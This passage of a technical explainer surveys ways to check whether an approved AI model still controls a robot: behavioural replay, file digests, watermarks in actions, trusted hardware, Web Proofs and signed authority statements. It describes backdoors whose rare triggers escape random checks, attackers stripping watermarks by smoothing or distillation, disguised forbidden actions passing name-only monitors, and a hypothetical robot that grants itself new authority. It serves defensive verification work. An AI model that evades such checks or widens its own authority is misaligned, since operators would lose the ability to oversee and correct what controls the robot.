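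Replay also depends on the approved model giving similar replies to the same input. Zhou measured this for nine commercial models at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched its own earlier replies with an average score of 0.987, but Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.169. The best cutoff for separating models was 0.146, so many genuine replies from Kimi would probably have failed. An operator should measure this consistency before relying on replay.

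Zhou also calculates how much a copy could differ from the approved model after passing *n* checks. With 99% confidence, the share of prompts on which it gives a clearly different reply is at most

1 − 0.01^(1/n)

The upper limit on how often the copy behaves differently is 8.8% after 50 checks, 2.3% after 200 and 0.9% after 500. This limit holds only if the checks are a random sample of the robot's normal work, and it doesn't cover how much harm the copy does when it behaves differently.

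A backdoor can stay within these limits. If its trigger appears in one of every 10,000 instructions, a routine check of 200 instructions has about a 2% chance of including it, and the operator would need to check about 46,000 for a 99% chance. If the trigger never appears in normal work, random checks won't find it, as the coverage bound implies.

An operator who holds the model file can check it directly by calculating its digest, which changes if anyone alters the file. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that the expected digest has to come from a trusted source. If it comes from the same compromised website as the file, a match shows only that the download is intact. A match with a trusted digest shows that the file is the approved one, but not that the approved file was free of backdoors.

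The operator can't see a hosted model's file. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* describes a pattern in a model's token probabilities that is practically infeasible to fake without direct access to the model's weights. Detecting this pattern requires the provider to return log-probabilities, and 4 of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 returned none. Trusted hardware can provide evidence of which file is running without log-probabilities.

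Behavioural fingerprints can be imitated, so a match is weaker evidence when someone has a reason to fake it.

### What to do after an alarm

In the example with 1,000 robots, a second check of the 11 flagged robots would leave about 0.9 true alarms and 0.1 false ones. If the two checks make independent errors, about 90% of the robots flagged twice would have a replaced model, compared with 9% of those flagged once. But if a harness update caused the first alarm, repeating the check with the same old references would probably cause another, so the operator should collect new references from a trusted deployment.

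*Who Is Behind the Harness?* uses three verdicts that would suit a check for replacement: the evidence supports the claimed identity, the evidence contradicts it by matching another enrolled model, or "unknown". The researchers treat a deviation as evidence of a change only if it persists when they repeat the probes.

The operator can restrict the robot while the second check is under way. A ground robot could move more slowly, stay out of areas with people, or need approval for each movement. The validator should enforce these limits, because a hostile model could ignore them if they were only in its prompt. For a drone in flight, the safest response is usually for the autopilot to hold position or return to the launch point, which it can do without the language model.

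New limits also change the model's inputs and how often the validator blocks it. The second check should use the original limits, in simulation or in a closed-off area, so that the results remain comparable.

**Reverting to a known model** could take very little time with a harness like ROSClaw, because it means changing one setting. The fallback should be a model the operator has already tested on that robot, such as a local copy with a verified digest. Selecting the approved model's name again at the same provider might reconnect the robot to the substitute.

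Before switching, the operator should save the harness's log, the full prompts and replies, the network records and any local model file. Otherwise the switch may destroy the best evidence of what happened.

**Investigate the cause.** The pattern of alarms can suggest where to look first.

| What the operator sees | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Many robots changed at the same time | Provider updates and new harness versions |
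| Only one robot changed | Its settings, network connection and local model file |
| Only the response times changed | Server load and hardware changes |
| Only long sessions look unusual | Whether the references came from short sessions |
| A few odd replies appear among normal ones | Whether the provider sends some requests to another model |

If the model runs in the cloud, the operator can also send the same saved histories through the robot's usual connection and directly to the developer's official service. If only the results from the usual connection differ from the old references, the cause is probably a reseller, the network or the robot's settings. If both sets of results differ in the same way, the developer has probably updated the model, and the operator would then have to decide whether to approve and enrol the new version.

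## Marked actions and signed evidence

A model's natural behaviour changes with the prompt and the harness, and another model may be able to imitate it. Two other methods don't depend on that behaviour. A developer can deliberately add a watermark, or attestation can provide signed evidence of which model is running.

### A watermark in the model's random numbers

*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, from June 2026, describes a mark for models that output movements, including both vision-language-action models and *world-action models*, which predict how a scene will change and then work out the movements that would produce that change. The method is meant for ownership disputes in which a developer suspects someone is reselling its model.

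Both kinds of model turn random numbers into movement. Before each short series of movements, called an action chunk, the model draws a list of random numbers from a bell curve. This list is the *seed*, and different seeds give slightly different movements for the same camera images and instruction. The watermark goes into the seed as follows:

1. A secret key determines which chunks carry the mark. In the experiments, this was at most five per episode (one attempt at a task).
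2. For each of those chunks, the key generates a reference list, *r*, that looks random to anyone without the key.
3. The software mixes the reference with the ordinary seed, *z*, to get z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βr.
4. The model turns the mixed seed into movements as usual.

The number β sets the strength of the mark. For example, β = 0.6 gives the mixed seed 0.8z + 0.6r. Its variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, the same as an ordinary seed's, so a single marked seed looks like any other. The experiments used β = 1, which replaces the ordinary seed z with r.

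Putting the mark into the seed makes it harder to filter out, because the model processes the seed before producing commands, which spreads the mark across many frequencies. For comparison, the researchers added a slow wave directly to the robot's commands. A filter that blocked the wave's frequencies changed the commands only modestly but cut single-episode detection from 82% to 17% for one model and from 95% to 18% for another.

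### From recorded commands to a verdict

The developer needs authorised access to a suspect robot to check it. The developer records the commands that reach the motors, which are only part of the model's output. In one test, the model output 32 numbers at each step and the robot arm used seven of them. The robot's software may also have smoothed, limited or delayed the commands.

The developer then works backwards from the commands to the key:

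1. A program searches for a seed that would make the developer's own copy of the model produce the recorded commands. It favours seeds that could plausibly have come from the bell curve, so that it doesn't explain the missing numbers with extreme values.
2. The program multiplies each number in the recovered seed by the matching number in the reference list and adds up the results. The total is high if the two lists are alike.
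3. It repeats this calculation with 32 decoy keys, then measures how many standard deviations the real key's score is above the decoys' average.
4. It adds up these standardised scores over several episodes and compares the total with a threshold that only 1% of wrong keys exceed.

Suppose the real key scores 9 in one episode, while the decoys average 1 with a standard deviation of 4. The standardised score is (9 − 1)/4 = 2. About one wrong key in 44 would do as well by chance, so a single episode is weak evidence. Sixteen such episodes would give a total standardised score of 32. A wrong key's total would be around 0 with a standard deviation of √16 = 4, so 32 is eight standard deviations above a wrong key's typical total.

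The researchers tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and LingBot-VA, a world-action model. Each controlled simulated robots in LIBERO-10, which uses one arm, and RoboTwin, which uses two.

| Model and robot suite | Task success without and with the mark | AUROC from one episode | Detection from 16 episodes | Average detection from 16 episodes after attacks on the commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
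| LingBot-VA, one arm | 94%, 96% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| LingBot-VA, two arms | 57%, 53% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5, one arm | 96%, 96% | 0.90 | 100% | 84% |
| π0.5, two arms | 50%, 57% | 0.85 | 100% | 100% |

The mark had little consistent effect on task success, which fell in one combination and rose in two. The false positive rate on unmarked runs stayed at or below the intended 1% in three of the four combinations but reached 2.4% for LingBot-VA with two arms.

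A developer can also give each customer a different key to identify whose copy has leaked. The correct key ranked first among 33 candidates every time with 16 episodes, but only 23% of the time with one episode of π0.5 on the two-armed robot.

An attacker can still remove the mark in some cases. For π0.5 with one arm, the strongest smoothing or random jitter cut detection to below 20%, even with 64 episodes, and the robot still completed its tasks. Training a new model to copy the marked model's outputs reduced detection to chance, but the attacker would then have to pay for training, which reselling was supposed to avoid.

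### Planted responses

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) describes GuardVLA, a method that puts the mark into the model's weights instead. In most of the tests, the developer hides a short secret message in the training images by slightly changing the pixels, then trains the model on those images. The trained model controls the robot normally, but the training leaves a trace in how it processes images.

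To find the trace, the developer replaces the model's projector, which passes visual information to the language part of the model, with a specially trained one, and replaces the part that outputs actions with a classifier. The classifier gives the probability that the model carries the mark.

Across three models, the classifier's average confidence was at least 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for models with no mark or with other messages. Task success changed by between −2.8 and +3.6 percentage points. The mark remained detectable after further training on unmarked data and after heavy rounding of the weights.

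These results provide less evidence about false accusations, because the researchers tested few unmarked models. Without the special projector, the classifier indicated with 98% confidence that an unmarked official model carried the mark. The full method avoided this error, but a convincing test would need many more unrelated models.

The two methods differ mainly in the access they need. An auditor can detect the seed watermark in motor commands, but Sun and colleagues' method requires the suspect model's provider to let the auditor connect their own components to the inside of the model. A dishonest provider could refuse, or connect the auditor to a marked copy while the robot runs a different model.

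### Marks that a camera can detect

An accident investigator may have neither the robot's commands nor access to the model. Amir and colleagues designed a mark called Colored Noise Coherency for this situation. Many robot control policies add a small random variation to each command. The method replaces that variation with noise concentrated in a secret range of frequencies. An auditor with the secret key can regenerate the noise and check whether the robot's motion follows it.

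The check uses *coherency*, which works like a correlation at a particular frequency. If *S* is the mark's power divided by the power of everything else at that frequency, then

coherency² = S/(S + 1)

Coherency is 0.5 when the mark is as strong as the interference and 0.9 when the mark is nine times as strong. It is useful because steady, linear mechanics don't change it. For example, an auditor can detect a mark in the motor forces by measuring only the robot's speed.

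On real wheeled robots, the researchers detected the mark from about 50 seconds of movement recorded by a motion-capture system. They tested ordinary camera views in simulation, where detection was nearly perfect. The simulated cameras stayed still and had a clear view throughout, so footage of a partly hidden robot would probably be much harder to use.

A follow-up paper, *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel* (Chang, Amir and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kind of noise to send short messages. Each possible symbol has its own noise pattern, and the auditor picks the pattern that best matches the motion. Four real robots each sent two bits in ten seconds, and the motion-capture system decoded them correctly in all 20 trials. Decoding a six-bit message from video of simulated robots playing football took 52 seconds.

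A robot could use such a message to broadcast which model is in control, but the software sending it could misreport the model. The message shows that the sender has the key but doesn't establish who the sender is. Chang and colleagues also note that a recording of an old message would still decode as valid.

An attacker who can change the robot's commands can also make the message nearly unreadable. In a simulated navigation task, adding strong random noise cut message accuracy from 100% to 16.5%, close to the 12.5% expected by chance. The robot's average distance from its goal increased by only 0.5%, because the random movements mostly cancelled out.

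### Why a missing mark doesn't prove replacement

A developer can use a watermark to detect stolen copies of a model more easily than an operator can use one to tell whether the approved model has been replaced.

Suppose the approved model carries the seed watermark and an auditor doesn't detect it after 16 episodes. Someone may have replaced the model, but the auditor would get the same result if a new motor controller smoothed the commands too much or the server restarted without the secret key. For π0.5 with one arm, the test failed to detect the watermark 16% of the time on average after the researchers altered the commands. In those cases, a developer looking for stolen copies would miss a theft, while an operator checking that the approved model is still running would get a false alarm.

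Finding the mark doesn't prove that the approved version is running either. The seed watermark survived fine-tuning in all four combinations, which helps a developer trace modified copies, but it would probably also survive in a copy that an attacker fine-tuned to add a backdoor. Cai and colleagues similarly point out that a provider could put the same text watermark on several different models.

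The operator also can't run these checks alone. Detecting the seed watermark requires the secret key and a copy of the model, and the developer has both. An operator who suspects the developer of substituting a different model would need an independent auditor to hold the key and the copy.

### General language models that issue tool calls

Neither the seed watermark nor GuardVLA applies directly to a general language model that issues tool calls. Such a model chooses one token at a time and has no continuous seed to mark. It also has no action-output part for GuardVLA to replace, and outsiders wouldn't normally have access to the internals of a hosted model.

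A mark in the robot's motion could still work, but it would identify the component that adds the noise. If GPT-5.2 chooses a destination and a marked controller drives the wheels, replacing GPT-5.2 with another model would leave the mark unchanged.

The model's provider could also mark the tool calls themselves by using a secret key to choose between equally good actions, such as reading the battery level before or after the laser scanner. A choice between two options can carry at most one bit, so a task with 6 to 15 such choices could carry at most 6 to 15 bits. The real number would be lower because many steps have only one sensible action. Combining many tasks would help, as it does with the seed watermark.

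### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

Attestation starts with a hash, or digest, of the model file. The developer can sign the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature shows that the developer approved a particular file, but not that a remote server is running it.

A *trusted execution environment* can provide that missing evidence. This is an isolated area of a processor, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what is inside. The process has four steps:

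1. The server loads the model and the program that runs it into the isolated area.
2. The hardware or trusted startup software computes hashes of what the server loaded.
3. The chip signs the hashes with a key that is linked to its manufacturer.
4. The operator checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

Cai and colleagues measured how much trusted hardware slows a small Llama model on one graphics processor. The delay before the first token rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds with one request, and from 68 to 79 milliseconds with 64 requests at once. The number of tokens per second fell by 15% with one request and 3% with 64. Such delays would hardly affect a robot that already waits one to three seconds for each decision.

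The operator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design instead of the provider's word. Attackers have extracted secret keys from some trusted hardware, so this trust isn't always justified. The provider also has to adopt the hardware and let outsiders verify the software that runs the model.

Trusted hardware can identify a model even when the provider hides the weights, because a hash can identify a file without revealing its contents. The hash alone doesn't show how the model behaves, so an operator could test the hosted model while the server attests to a particular hash, then require the same hash every day. This daily check would detect a silent update, which would change the hash, but not a backdoor that was already in the file.

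A provider could instead prove mathematically that it ran the right model, without trusted hardware, but this is currently impractical for large models. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead at 100 to 10,000 times normal computation. At that rate, a two-second reply would take between about three minutes and five and a half hours.

### VET: proving where a reply came from

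Many agents send requests to a model through someone else's computer. This host poses a different threat, since it could switch models or invent replies. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a system by Grigor and colleagues, lets an outsider check replies without trusting the host.

Each agent has an Agent Identity Document, which lists its model, its tools and how to verify each of them. The hash of this document is the agent's identity, so changing the listed model changes the identity. For hosted models, the main form of evidence is a *Web Proof*:

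1. The host and an independent notary jointly set up an encrypted connection to the model's provider. Neither can complete it alone.
2. The host sends the request and receives the reply. The notary can't read either.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation, which prevents the host from changing it later.
4. The host shows the relevant parts to an auditor, who checks them against the notary's signature. It can keep other parts secret, such as its password for the service.

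VET works when the model's weights are hidden. A host that redirected a robot's requests to a different company couldn't produce a valid proof. But VET assumes that the notary and the provider are honest. If the provider ran a cheaper model under the same name, the proof would still be valid, because the reply did come from the named provider.

A Web Proof adds little for an operator who runs the robot's harness, because an ordinary encrypted connection already authenticates the provider's server. It would be more useful to an accident investigator or a customer who doesn't trust the company running the robot. That company could withhold an embarrassing proof, so the investigator should request a proof for every movement and treat any missing proof as suspicious.

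Grigor and colleagues tested VET on software agents, including one that trades financial assets. Requests with a Web Proof usually took less than three times as long as requests without one. A two-second reply could therefore take up to six seconds. That delay might be acceptable for a parked robot but awkward for one in the middle of a task.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure: checking before the agent acts

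*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes checks for AI agents that work across different organisations. Before an agent acts, ATI verifies its identity and compares its model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions. If any differs, the agent can't act.

A simulation study published in November 2026 tested the check against 14 kinds of attack. One attack secretly replaced an agent's model with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Without the check, this attack succeeded in all 75 trials because the substitute did the agent's job. The check stopped it 100% of the time, and raised the stop rate for altered system prompts from 27% to 100%.

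The perfect score came from a check that ran in the same program as the simulated agents and had accurate information about which model each one was using. It shows that ATI blocks a replaced model when it receives a true report. The test did not cover the hard part of attestation, which is getting a true report from a computer that an attacker may control.

The software that Nguyen and Husain released relies on a signed report from the computer hosting the agent. They acknowledge that a compromised host could send a false report, and they haven't built the hardware protection that would help prevent this. If the agent uses a model run by an outside provider, even an uncompromised host may be able to report only the name of the model it requested. ATI would then miss a change the provider made to the model without announcing it.

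ATI could still be useful on a robot, because its checks also cover the prompt and tools, which can change a robot's behaviour as much as a new model can. The checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds per request. But in the simulation, ATI verified the model only when a request first arrived, so a robot on a long task would need repeated checks.

### Identity as a signed statement of authority

Attestation is also difficult for a robot that learns, because its weights may change every day. A hash would be out of date after the first update, and a behavioural fingerprint might be out of date soon after. Qin and colleagues propose attaching the robot's identity to a signed statement of its authority instead.

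The statement sets out what the robot is for, what it must not do, which abilities it has, which bodies it may control, and who may update it. The hash of this statement is the robot's identity. The robot can keep learning within these limits, and a signed log records each change. Giving it more authority, a new body or a new model supplier requires the operator's signature and creates a new hash.

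A robot might learn to grip glasses lower down because a shelf bends. This is ordinary learning and doesn't change the robot's identity. But if the robot concluded that it could ignore its grip limits whenever it was uncertain, it would be giving itself new authority, and the software should block the change.

Enforcement depends on a monitor that checks what each action would do. Qin and colleagues tried 32 ways of disguising forbidden actions in a software test. A monitor that checked only the names of actions allowed 75% of them, while one that tracked their actual effects allowed none. The test used a limited set of actions, and the researchers say that reliable monitoring of unrestricted actions remains unsolved. They also built the system they present as an example.

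The proposal makes substitution a breach of the rules, but doesn't detect it. If a supplier secretly changed the model, the signed statement and its hash would stay the same. Behavioural tests might also miss the change, since the researchers' 24-item test battery couldn't distinguish two models. The researchers suggest using cryptographic or hardware evidence to guard against suppliers who adapt to such tests. Anyone who steals the operator's key can authorise changes, and an operator who has to sign too often may stop reading the requests.

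The statement is most useful for robots that keep learning. Many robots that use a hosted language model don't retrain it, so a hash of the approved file could remain valid until the next update.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

| Evidence | What a positive result supports | What the checker must trust | If the provider hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural fingerprint | The robot behaves like an enrolled model | The reference traces and the log | It works, but a substitute may imitate the model |
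| Seed watermark | A marked model, or a modified copy, produced the commands | The holder of the key and the recorded commands | The provider or a trusted auditor must run the check |
| Planted response | The model came from the marked one | The provider, to connect the model that is really in use | It needs access to the model's internal parts |
| Trusted hardware | The server is running a file with the approved hash | The chip maker and the verified software | It works if the provider adopts it |
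| Web Proof | The named provider sent this reply | The notary and the provider | It works, but misses a substitution by the provider |
| ATI report | The host reports an approved model, prompt and tools | The host | It may confirm only the model's name |
| Signed statement of authority | The operator authorised these limits and this supplier | The operator's key and the monitor | It works, but doesn't reveal a secret substitution |

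Trusted hardware comes closest to answering the operator's question, but an attacker could still change a reply between an attested server and the robot. The server could sign every tool call inside the trusted hardware, along with the request it answers and the time. The validator on the robot would then block any call with a missing, invalid or outdated signature. This would protect a robot like the vacuum cleaner whose messages researchers intercepted, as long as the attacker couldn't also alter the validator.
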